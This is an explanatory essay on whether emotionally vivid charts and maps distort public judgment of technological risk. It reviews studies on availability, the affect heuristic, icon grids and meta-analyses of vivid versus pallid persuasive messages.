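# Do emotionally vivid data displays distort public judgment about technological risk?

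## What is a vivid data display, and when does it distort judgment?

Governments, newsrooms and researchers use charts, maps, tables and dashboards to tell the public about dangers such as epidemics, wildfires and new technologies. A vivid data display has added features that hold attention and arouse feeling, such as alarming colour, pictures, animation, individual stories or the viewer's own location. A plain display gives the same data without them, as a table, a sentence or a grey chart. The added features may bring people's estimates of a danger closer to the evidence, or they may only make the danger more salient, meaning more prominent in attention or memory when people judge it.

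Suppose a health department wants to publish infection rates for every county in a state. It could print a grey table with a row for each county and a column for each week. It could also post an animated map on which counties turn from pale pink to dark red as the weeks pass. Every number behind the map is in the table. Someone who watches the map will probably come away more worried than someone who reads the table, but not necessarily with a better idea of the chance of infection in their own county.

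Real pairs of displays seldom differ only in vividness. In Esri's *Mapping coronavirus responsibly* (2020), the cartographer Kenneth Field mapped China's outbreak in two ways. One map shaded provinces red by total cases, and put Hubei, with over 65,000 cases, in the same top class as four provinces with far fewer. The other used blue-green and showed cases per head, which set Hubei apart at 111 per 100,000 people, while every other region had fewer than 3. Field objected to red because it connotes danger and death, and death from the virus was still very rare. But the maps differed in both colour and measure, so a reader who judged the risk differently from each map might have been reacting to either.

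### The features that make a display vivid

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the usual definition in 1980: information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to call up images, and close to the person in time, space or sensory experience. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) lists how experimenters have varied vividness: a picture or no picture, concrete or abstract words, a personal story or statistics. These treatments are different enough that a result for one may not hold for the others.

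Lan, Wu and Cao (2023), in *Affective Visualization Design*, catalogued 61 projects whose makers said they wanted to influence emotion. Of these, 52% used realistic or metaphorical imagery, 28% used colour, 26% used movement, 26% used a personal setting such as the viewer's own town, and 16% showed the individual people behind the numbers. Many of these techniques have never had a controlled test, and the tests that exist sometimes conflict. For example, showing the people behind the data had no significant effect on empathy in one experiment and a small effect in a larger one.

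Animation and interactivity also need to be distinguished, because they often appear together. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, count a graphic as animated if it moves, whether or not the viewer does anything, and as interactive if the viewer can click, enter information or draw. Interactivity only partly fits the 1980 definition. A slider that lets viewers change an assumption is not emotional in itself, but a map that asks for a postcode can make the danger seem nearer. Only 24 of the 181 graphics studies in their review of health probabilities used either feature, so most of what researchers know about risk graphics concerns still images.

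A vivid design also does not always produce a vivid impression. In *Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University asked 400 American adults to imagine owning a home with a 1%, 5% or 9% chance of wildfire damage over 30 years. Participants saw the chance as text, as grey or orange squares, or as grey or orange burning houses. The orange burning houses evoked fewer mental images than the grey squares, although the researchers had expected them to evoke the most. People who saw grey squares mentioned 3.2 distinct ideas on average, against 2.2 for orange houses, and 49% of them pictured a fire affecting themselves or people they knew, against 30%. The researchers think a drawing of a burning house may keep viewers from picturing their own. Overall, the format did not significantly affect negative feeling or what people would pay for protection.

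Some distortion has nothing to do with emotion. On a shaded map, larger regions take up more colour however few people live there, so, as Canadian Geographic pointed out, five COVID-19 cases in thinly populated Nunavut would colour roughly a fifth of Canada. A table of the same cases avoids this problem. If people misjudge the risk from a red map of Canada, the cause may be the land area of the regions rather than an emotional response to the red.

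### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers often use the word "risk" for several different things they ask viewers about. One is concern, which is how worried a person says they are, and that rating has no correct value. Concern also differs from the mood of the display. *Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations* (2025) separates the emotion a display connotes from the emotion a viewer feels. For example, a viewer may agree that a red map looks frightening but remain calm.

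Perceived risk is how likely or how severe a person judges a harm to be. A numerical estimate such as "about 10%" can be compared directly with the evidence, but a mark on a slider cannot. In one experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, with a survey sample of 2,500, people rated several chances of dying from the infection on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Ratings of the same chance differed depending on whether it was written as a percentage or as a frequency. We cannot tell which group's ratings were right, because the slider has no correct position for a 5% risk.

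Accuracy is how close a person's estimate is to a benchmark, the best available estimate of the risk. Measuring it requires a numerical answer and a trusted benchmark, and many studies of emotional displays lack one or both.

Behaviour, meaning what people do or at least say they will do, can be judged against its own benchmark. A 5% chance of losing $80,000 is an expected loss of $4,000, and the wildfire researchers counted anyone who would pay more than that for complete protection as risk-averse. This is a preference, not an error, since many sensible people pay more than the expected loss for insurance. The display's design had little effect on these payments. People's level of concern before the experiment mattered more, with each extra point on a ten-point scale associated with about $750 in additional payment.

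Researchers usually compare such results across studies using the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, about 58 of every 100 people who saw the vivid version will score above the average of those who saw the plain one, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

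Raising people's sense of risk does not reliably change their behaviour. In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, Sheeran, Harris and Epton pooled experiments that had succeeded in raising it. The direct effects on intentions and behaviour were generally small, but they were larger when people also became more confident that they could do something useful about the danger. In the vaccination trials pooled in *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, the messages raised people's appraisal of the risk by d = 0.16 and their intention to get vaccinated by d = 0.14. Only the first effect was statistically significant, and only barely, but the two are almost the same size, so the results don't support a fine distinction between them.

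Concern matters, but higher concern alone doesn't show whether a display did good or harm. Growing more worried may move people toward the truth if they had underrated a danger, and probably moves them away from it if they had overrated it. Stronger feeling can also accompany finer judgment. In an experiment reported in *Too Worried to Judge*, people saw chances of illness as rows of icons or as number frequencies. The icons had more emotional impact and were the only format in which people rated a 20% chance and a 33% chance differently.

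### A worked example with two counties

In the health department example, the true risk of infection over some period might be 2% in one county and 40% in another. Before seeing any display, people might guess 15% for the low-risk county and 20% for the high-risk one. A "shifting map" that is alarming all over would raise both guesses by 15 points, to 30% and 35%. A "sorting map" would lower the guess for the low-risk county to 5% and raise the guess for the high-risk county to 35%.

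A standard score for such guesses is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the guess and the true risk, averaged over the counties. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Before anyone sees a map, the guesses miss by 0.13 and 0.20, so the mean squared error is (0.0169 + 0.0400) / 2, or about 0.028.

| | True risk | Guess with no map | After the shifting map | After the sorting map |
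|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk county | 2% | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| High-risk county | 40% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Average of the two | 21% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 20% |
| Gap between the two | 38 points | 5 points | 5 points | 30 points |
| Mean squared error | | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

Both maps raise average perceived risk, and the shifting map raises it more. But the shifting map increases the error in people's guesses by about two-fifths, while the sorting map removes nearly all of it. A study that reported only the average would therefore make the shifting map look more effective.

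If the researchers had run their study only in the high-risk county, the shifting map would have looked like an improvement. Both maps move the guess there from 20% to 35%, which cuts the error from 20 points to 5. The shifting map does harm only in the other county, where it raises the guess from 13 points too high to 28 points too high. Studies of frightening displays risk missing this harm, because people tend to build and test such displays where the danger is large and the public seems complacent.

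The shifting map produces an overall shift, moving everyone's estimates in the same direction whether they were too low or too high before. The sorting map improves discrimination, the ability to tell larger risks from smaller ones. Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely occurs. When there are only a few estimates to score, closeness to the benchmark serves as a substitute for calibration. The terms come partly from medical statistics. *Calibration*, a paper on models that predict illness, points out that a model can have good discrimination and still overestimate every patient's risk.

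Raising both guesses by the same amount can do little to reduce the error in this example. Mean squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance of the misses. Before people see any map, their average guess is 3.5 points too low, which contributes only 0.001 of the 0.028. The other 0.027 comes from their failure to tell the counties apart, and a uniform shift doesn't change it. The best uniform shift is 3.5 points, and any shift above 7 points makes the error larger than no shift at all.

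Witteman, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2014), in *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, found something like both patterns in one experiment. They had 3,630 American adults enter their health details into a calculator that estimated their ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, then showed each person the result in one of ten animated grids. In some grids, the squares representing affected people appeared at scattered positions before settling into a block. This animation had a sorting effect, lowering the average rating on a 0-to-9 scale from 3.2 to 3.0 among people at lower risk and raising it from 4.1 to 4.6 among those at very high risk. Adding an avatar, a small figure representing the viewer, raised the overall average from 3.3 to 3.5, which is closer to a shift. With a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, the avatar's effect was a d of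 roughly 0.1.

Both results are fragile, since they lost statistical significance when the researchers left out people whose risk was below 1% or above 30%. The rating also averaged worry with how big and how likely the risk felt, so it mixes concern with perceived risk. The scattered animation, which brought ratings closer to actual risk, slightly lowered people's intentions to eat well and exercise, from 5.2 to 4.9.

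A health officer might reasonably prefer the shifting map anyway, if needless caution in the safe county does little harm and complacency in the dangerous one leads to deaths. Weinstein and Sandman's (1993) *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, illustrated with messages about radon gas in homes, allows for this. Its seven criteria include discrimination, which is whether people facing a greater hazard perceive a greater risk, and whether a message's failures are of the more acceptable kind. This second criterion can justify the map as a tool for getting people to act, even though the map does not make their estimates more accurate.

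### What experiments and field studies can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who sees a map and who sees a table. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the display. But the setting is artificial, because participants usually see the display once and answer within minutes, and the danger may be hypothetical.

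Field studies follow people who see real displays in ordinary life, sometimes for months, with their own health or money at stake. But people who check an infection dashboard every day may already have been worried, and a map turns red because the outbreak is growing, which is frightening in itself. To separate the effect of the display from the effect of the danger, researchers need an accident of timing or geography that exposed some people to the display but not others who were otherwise similar.

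### Why technological risks are hard to score

Both kinds of study need a benchmark to measure accuracy. Heart disease has one because doctors have followed many patients for years, and some technologies have one because officials have counted deaths on roads, in airliners and in mines for generations. Even with a long record, analysts must choose how to calculate the risk. Accidental deaths in American coal mining fell over time per ton of coal but rose per miner, so someone who believed that mining was becoming more dangerous could be right or wrong depending on the measure. An appendix to *Improving Risk Communication*, a report from the National Academies in the United States, calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived. That seems too strong for road deaths, where anyone can check a guess against a firm count, but it is a fair warning about newer technologies,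 where the expert's figure is also a judgment.

Records on new technologies are short and go out of date quickly because the products keep changing. Data on job losses from artificial intelligence cover a few years and are disputed, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Researchers can still test whether people understood a display and measure how much it changed their estimates, but without a benchmark they cannot tell whether the estimates became more accurate.

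## How can a display change a risk judgment when the data stay the same?

Even without a benchmark, researchers can ask how a display changes a judgment. In the county example, the red map and the grey table show the same infection rates. If people who see the map judge the risk differently, something other than the numbers must cause the difference. The map might call up a memory or a feeling, or one layout might make a comparison easier. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms of all these kinds, most of them based on well-known early experiments, several of which have replicated poorly.

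### Availability

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember. It fails when something is memorable for another reason, which might be a photograph or an animated map.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which of each pair killed more Americans. Only 42% of the students chose asthma over tornadoes, although asthma killed about twenty times as many people. About a fifth of each group knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined.

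In another experiment, 74 people estimated how many deaths each of 41 causes led to in a year. To give everyone a starting point, the researchers told some of them that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000. They also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days of 1975. The estimates below are geometric means, which keep a few extreme guesses from dominating.

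| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by people told about roads | Estimate by people told about electrocution | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 | 29 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 12 |

Both groups put homicide above suicide, and the newspaper had reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides. But both groups' estimates for homicide were less than half the real figure, so it is too simple to say that people overestimate dramatic deaths. People generally guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted homicide as overestimated only relative to other causes of similar frequency.

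The starting number also affected people's estimates, though it wasn't emotional. People who had heard the figure for road deaths gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes. Printing a large, familiar number beside a grey chart might therefore raise people's estimates of the risks it shows.

The 1978 paper did not test statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death differently from quiet ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks*, using the original American data and two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. He compared each cause's rank in the death statistics with its rank in media coverage and in people's estimates. The media coverage data were over 2,000 times as likely if the media over-reported dramatic deaths than if they treated both kinds alike. People's estimates showed a matching distortion only in the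 American data. When Pachur pooled all three datasets, the evidence favoured no distortion in people's estimates by about 7 to 1.

The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three countries. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the news as poor evidence. Because his method uses ranks, it would miss the error of someone who thinks tornadoes kill 688 people rather than 90 but still places them correctly near the bottom. It also concerns estimated deaths, so the news could still make people more worried about tornadoes.

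Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, reports similar evidence from an experiment with 143 people. The experiment varied how many deaths in their social network participants had to think of, and used images to vary how emotional the risks felt. Thinking of more deaths raised people's estimates of mortality, and it had a stronger effect than the images did. If this carries over to displays, a chart that reminds viewers of people they know should raise their estimates more than a dramatic picture of strangers would. Neither researcher tested a map or a chart, though.

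### The affect heuristic

People may also judge how risky a technology such as nuclear power is by how they feel about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, called this shortcut the affect heuristic, "affect" being psychologists' term for a sense that something is good or bad. They used it to explain why people who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial, even though dangerous technologies that stay in use tend to be useful, since people would hardly tolerate them otherwise.

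If feeling leads people to rate riskier items as less beneficial, people in a hurry should show this pattern more strongly. Researchers had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, and allowed about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. For a typical item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. Calculating the correlation within each person's ratings gave a smaller gap between the groups, which was only borderline significant.

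The researchers then gave 213 Oregon students short passages that covered either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After reading a passage about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits. Individual responses varied a lot. Only half of all attempts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction, and when one did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time.

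Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the passage experiment with 1,552 American and British adults and found the same link, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. The replication supports a causal connection between risk and benefit ratings, but it does not show that feeling is responsible, because neither team measured how people felt about each technology as they read. Many people may just take "risky" to mean "bad". The link was somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood, which hints at a role for feeling but is far from proof.

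For displays, the prediction is that a map with an alarming red glow around each nuclear plant could make people judge nuclear electricity less beneficial, even though the map has no data on benefits. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment that Efendic and colleagues cite, in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's perceived risk. But a photograph of a flood also shows how deep the water gets, so feeling may not explain the whole effect.

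### Risk as feelings, and the burning houses

In 2001, George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a theory they called risk as feelings. They separated the dread a person feels now from the emotions the person expects to feel later, and argued that immediate dread can drive behaviour even when it conflicts with the person's own estimate of the danger. A nervous flyer may know that the plane is very unlikely to crash and still take the train. Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors*, note that in this theory the vividness of a threat is one source of such feelings. A frightening picture could thus make people more cautious without changing their estimate of the danger.

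The wildfire experiment in *Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* examined each step of this route. It presented risk in five formats, ranging from plain text to orange burning houses. Participants said what they would pay for protection, then rated their mental images and feelings. The researchers had screened 1,014 people to invite equal numbers with low and high concern about fire, because they predicted that the more concrete formats would most affect people who already worried about it.

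Where the displays produced different results, the differences ran in the opposite direction. Grey squares produced more mental images than orange houses, by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale. Among the most worried participants, orange houses produced images more than a point less vivid than those produced by text, grey squares or grey houses. Text did not produce more images than the grids, and the researchers suggest that a grid gives people something to build on in imagination.

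An exploratory analysis then tested whether the display affected caution, meaning payment above the expected loss, through mental images and then negative feeling. Each of the three links was statistically significant, with strengths of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.16 in standardised units, where 1 would be a one-for-one relation. Multiplying them gives the effect along the whole chain, which is about 0.01. That is less than a tenth of the total effect on caution of seeing grey squares rather than orange houses, which was 0.13 and not significant (p = .06). Prior concern had a larger effect on caution than the display did, at 0.20.

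Even this small chain is uncertain, because the researchers assigned only the display at random. An anxious person might picture more, feel worse and pay more without the mental images causing the feelings or the payment. The model failed when the researchers put feeling before imagery, which slightly supports the chain. But the paper also cites an experiment with the opposite lesson for designers, in which people facing a hypothetical fire were more likely to evacuate if they had seen burning houses instead of squares. It is unclear how a more realistic icon affects caution.

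In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) used imagined scenes instead of pictures. They assigned 277 people in Bergen, Norway, to four groups. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby. Another imagined the same attack as something that could have happened on a past trip. A third thought in general terms about three kinds of terror attack, and a control group went straight to the questions.

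The two groups that imagined an attack rated the vividness of their thoughts at about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the group that thought about attacks in the abstract (d of about 1). Their perceived risk of terrorism did not rise, however. It averaged 2.67 for the imagined future attack and 2.58 for the imagined past one, compared with 2.64 in the control group. The group that thought about attacks in the abstract had the highest average, 3.05, but the differences between groups were not significant.

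The study was large enough to detect only a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. Bø and Wolff offer another explanation: people already have vivid images of terrorism from the news, so one more adds nothing. They contrast their result with that of an earlier study, in which imagining environmental problems made those problems seem more likely. On this account, imagery changes judgments only of hazards that people cannot already picture.

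Emotions unrelated to the danger seem to matter less than the theory might suggest. Alempaki and coauthors primed over 1,900 participants with good or bad experiences and found no systematic effect on how much risk they took, and their results did not support fear as the mechanism. Participants who felt better did take more risk, however. A gloomy dashboard would probably change what people do only if it made them feel bad about the danger itself.

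### Emotional outcomes and ignored probabilities

Another proposal is that emotion makes people insensitive to probability. If a disease is horrible enough to think about, a 1% chance and a 10% chance of catching it may feel much alike. A vivid display would then make people worse at telling likely harms from unlikely ones, even if it didn't change their average judgment of risk.

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports the classic evidence. People choosing between an emotionally rich prize and an emotionally poor one, such as cash, preferred the emotionally poor prize when they were certain to receive whichever they chose. They preferred the emotionally rich prize when the chance of winning either was low. Apparently, going from certainty to a small chance reduced the appeal of the emotionally poor prize more.

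Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this study in *Many Labs 2*, a large project on whether psychological findings hold up across samples and settings. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an online atlas of replications, the attempt failed. The odds of choosing the emotional prize were 0.87 times as high when the prize was uncertain, whereas the theory requires them to be higher. The effect was tiny (d = −0.08), but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.13 to −0.03, excludes even a small effect in the predicted direction.

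A related idea, that dread of some outcomes makes people ignore probability, has a little more support. Hayakawa (2023) cites research from 1992 in which people with strong negative feelings about cancer thought that any exposure to a carcinogen was highly risky, whatever the amount. That research concerned dose rather than probability, though, and the response may reflect a belief about how carcinogens work as much as an emotion. In *Too Worried to Judge*, the more emotional format was associated with finer discrimination. Emotion therefore does not make people ignore probability as a general rule, although dread of some outcomes may.

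### Graphics that leave out the people unharmed

Eric Stone and colleagues, in papers from 1997 and 2003, studied a mechanism that doesn't depend on emotion. Many risk graphics show the people harmed and leave out everyone else. Stone's group argued that such a graphic makes people more averse to a small risk than the same numbers in print, because it draws attention to the number harmed and away from the size of the whole population.

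Suppose a safety device cuts yearly deaths among its users from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A chart with two bars, one half as tall as the other, correctly shows that the device halves the risk. But if the taller bar is 2 centimetres high, a bar for all 10,000 users on the same scale would be 100 metres high, and nearly all of it would represent people who survive with or without the device. The device raises a user's chance of surviving the year from 99.98% to 99.99%.

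Suppose a second device cuts deaths from 4,000 in 10,000 to 2,000 in 10,000. The designer would draw the same two bars, but this device saves 2,000 lives for every 10,000 users, while the first saves one. At $50 each, the first device costs $500,000 per life saved and the second costs $250. Readers could not work that out from the bars, and anyone judging by their height would think the two devices equally worth buying.

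The bars can still suit some purposes. If 300 million people in a country used the first device, it would prevent 30,000 deaths a year, and a health minister might reasonably care more about that than about each user's tiny benefit. A grid of 10,000 squares with two coloured in, beside a grid with one, shows the whole group but could make the device look pointless. Printing the number of people the change affects beside the picture would fix this.

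People can misread a chance even when a chart shows it against the whole. In *Let's Gamble* (Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, 2019), 406 people played lotteries for real money after reading the chance of winning from an icon grid, pie, bar, triangle or circle. All five were plain displays that showed the winning share against the whole. People overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones with every chart, and their errors were smallest for icons and largest for circles. In a second experiment with 300 people, icons tended to lead to economically sound choices, while triangles and circles encouraged gambling.

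Medical evidence suggests that an effective graphic can lower concern, which fits the idea that seeing the people who were not harmed can calm viewers. Bancilhon and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients who saw a disease risk as numbers rated the disease as more serious than patients who saw it as icons. Sobkow and colleagues cite another, from the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which Americans who saw graphics of the chances of infection and death understood the risk more accurately and felt less fear.

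### Dread and unfamiliarity

The mechanisms above could apply to any danger, but people's responses also depend on the danger itself. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of qualities and found that the ratings fell along two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Sobkow and colleagues link dread to a lack of control and to catastrophic or fatal consequences. Unfamiliar hazards are those that are new or that people cannot observe. The more dread people associate with a hazard, the riskier they tend to judge it.

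In one of Slovic's surveys, experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the other groups did, and judged X-rays, surgery and swimming more risky. The experts were mostly thinking about deaths. Laypeople may have had other reasonable concerns, such as whether an accident could be catastrophic or whether they had any say in accepting the plant, so their higher ratings of nuclear power were not necessarily mistakes about the death toll. Heard and Rakow (2021) add that how risky an event seems can depend on the emotional qualities of its description as well as those of the event itself. A designer could therefore change how risky something seems without changing the data.

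Evidence on the other mechanisms suggests that displays of new technologies could be unusually potent. Pachur found that people estimate deaths partly from cases in their own social circle. Few people know anyone harmed by a brand-new technology, so a map or news graphic may be nearly all the information they have. If Bø and Wolff are right that imagery matters mainly for hazards people cannot already picture, a designer's picture should matter especially for new technologies. Existing feelings can also colour how people interpret later information. Efendic and colleagues cite a study in which people evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power because of the feelings they already attached to it.

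This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because no study here compared the same vivid display for a familiar technology and an unfamiliar one. The wildfire experiment may also complicate the argument. A drawn fire seemed to displace people's own images, but someone with no images of a new technology has none to displace. A picture might then frighten them more, or it might fix their attention on one scenario and make others harder to think of.

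### Which links hold up

The firmest causal result, confirmed with 1,552 participants, is that information about a technology's risks changes people's opinion of its benefits, though researchers have not yet shown that feeling connects the two. A chart with two bars can hide the size of a risk as a matter of simple arithmetic, and people misread proportions across the chart experiments. Three surveys and one small experiment give reasonably good support for the idea that people draw on personal memories when they estimate how often something kills people.

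The evidence is much weaker for the familiar claim that lurid pictures frighten people and that this fear inflates their risk estimates. Over-reporting of dramatic deaths does not reliably lead people to overestimate them. In the large replication, emotional prizes did not make people neglect probability, and vividly imagining a terror attack did not raise its perceived risk. The wildfire study found every link from picture to caution, but the indirect effect of the picture on caution was only about a hundredth of a standard unit.

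Some of the best-supported ways to mislead people with a display therefore don't depend on vivid colour. To find out how much vividness adds, an experimenter could show people the same risk in four versions, with and without the unharmed population, and with and without alarming colour and pictures. If leaving out the unharmed population caused most of the distortion, toning down the colours would do little to improve judgment.

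## Does vividness change minds as much as communicators believe?

Researchers in advertising and persuasion began testing vividness decades ago, usually by showing people either a colourful or a "pallid" version of the same message, such as an advertisement or a health leaflet, and comparing how far each version moves people toward the message's position. This measures persuasion rather than accuracy, so a vivid leaflet that overstated a danger could still do well. But the experiments do test the belief that a more vivid message persuades better, which probably lies behind many vivid displays. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) described this belief as common among marketing practitioners.

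### Early doubts

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies and judged the effect of vividness, in a phrase that Blondé and Girandola quote, "weak if existent at all". They also suggested that experiments might miss a real effect because participants read whatever the researchers hand them, so a dull message gets as much attention as a vivid one. On a busy street, vividness may help people notice a poster among everything else they could look at.

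Collins and colleagues (1988) proposed that vividness mostly creates an illusion of persuasiveness. In their two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but their own attitudes moved no further than those of people who received the non-vivid version. The evidence is thin, because Blondé and Girandola list only 33 students for this study, and a true effect anywhere from about d = −0.8 to 0.6 would fit the result. If the pattern holds, though, a designer cannot find out whether a map changes minds by asking viewers how convincing it looks.

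Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, directly tested the attention argument with recorded messages. Some participants knew that the researchers expected them to listen, while others could attend to whatever they liked. Frey and Eagly expected vividness to help with the second group. Instead, for that group, the vivid messages were less memorable and less persuasive than the pallid ones, apparently because the colourful language and metaphors got in the way of the argument.

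Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, noticed that the imagery in one of these messages worked against its argument. The message was that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want, and the vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Anyone who pictures a foaming martyr on their own flight will probably want to hear about the threat.

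Smith and Shaffer tested whether vivid images help a message only when they fit its point. They gave 45 students a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The pallid version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version used fitting images, such as "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while the other used images that didn't fit, such as reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students who read the version with fitting images later recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for those who read either of the other versions.

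It is sensible to match vivid material to the argument, but a good fit does not guarantee success. The burning houses in the wildfire experiment suited their subject but evoked fewer mental images than grey squares. When Blondé and Girandola sorted 31 experiments by whether the vivid material fitted the argument, they found no significant difference in how far attitudes moved.

### What the pooled experiments show

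The summary most favourable to communicators is Blondé and Girandola's 2016 meta-analysis of 43 experiments from 27 articles. Vivid messages outperformed pallid ones by d = 0.31 on attitudes and d = 0.39 on stated intentions. The effect on attitudes would put about 62 of every 100 people who saw a vivid message above the pallid group's average.

The paper reports 7,575 participants, but that figure adds the 4,468 people measured on attitude to the 3,107 measured on intention, and 17 experiments measured both. Counting each person once gives about 5,200.

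Some of the largest effects came from very small experiments, including one of d = 1.82 with 40 students. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22, roughly half their original values. These lower averages may understate the effect, because effects were between 0.26 and 0.33 in the three largest experiments that measured attitude, which had 288 to 445 people each. However, all three varied only the wording, comparing abstract with concrete language.

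Missing studies are a bigger worry because Blondé and Girandola excluded experiments that reported a non-significant result without the averages behind it. Of 57 eligible articles, they dropped 30 because they could not get the full text or the necessary figures. Researchers often report non-significant results briefly, so this rule probably removed more of them than significant ones and raised the average effect. A standard test for missing small studies gave p = .07 for attitude and .09 for intention, and Blondé and Girandola concluded that publication bias was unlikely. Those values are too close to the usual threshold to be reassuring, especially since the plots of the results were visibly lopsided.

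The meta-analysis is also hard to apply to risk displays. Students made up the sample in 81% of the experiments, and none of the 43 comparisons tested a vivid chart or map against a plain one showing the same data. When statistics or scientific diagrams were used, they were usually the pallid version, and a photograph or personal story was the vivid one. Even if these experiments show that a photograph persuades better than a diagram, they did not test whether a red map persuades better than a grey one.

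None of the pooled outcomes measured accuracy either. The effect on attitudes was 0.41 larger for positive topics, such as products for sale, than for negative ones, such as disease. That gap is bigger than the overall average effect, so vividness may do little to change attitudes on the negative topics that risk displays cover.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compared vividness with 29 other choices persuaders make, such as using humour or telling a story. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The median advantage of the better option was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a d of 0.2. The advantage for vividness was larger than most, but this is not independent support, because O'Keefe and Hoeken took their vividness data from Blondé and Girandola.

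They also calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. An average can be firmly above zero even when individual results fall on both sides of zero. The table shows seven of the thirty choices, with the correlations converted to d.

| Design choice | Studies | Average advantage (d) | Likely range in a new study (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
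| Vivid rather than pallid | 37 | 0.30 | −0.34 to 0.98 |
| Strong rather than weak threat | 48 | 0.20 | −0.86 to 1.32 |
| Story rather than no story | 34 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.49 |
| Statistics rather than a story as evidence | 16 | 0.09 | −0.65 to 0.83 |
| Identifiable rather than anonymous victim | 41 | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Text with a picture rather than text alone | 20 | 0.11 | −0.49 to 0.73 |
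| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.86 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the range included zero. For vividness, the range implies that roughly one new comparison in six would favour the less vivid message. The two exceptions were a verbal sales technique and offering more evidence, which had an average advantage about 1.5 times that of vividness.

To test the common defence that each message design technique works for the right audience or topic, O'Keefe and Hoeken recalculated the ranges under 93 specific conditions, and 90 of the ranges still included zero. They stress that small differences between versions do not mean that messages fail to persuade, since two versions of a leaflet can both work well.

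### Frightening messages and personal stories

Health campaigners often use fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments on them in 2015. Some compared a frightening message with a milder one and others with no message at all, so the pooled average mixes the effect of adding fear with the effect of saying anything. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore excluded that average and used 48 studies that compared strong threats with weak ones, which gave the average of 0.20 in the table. The range around 0.20 is so wide that a frightening message could plausibly do much better or much worse than a mild one.

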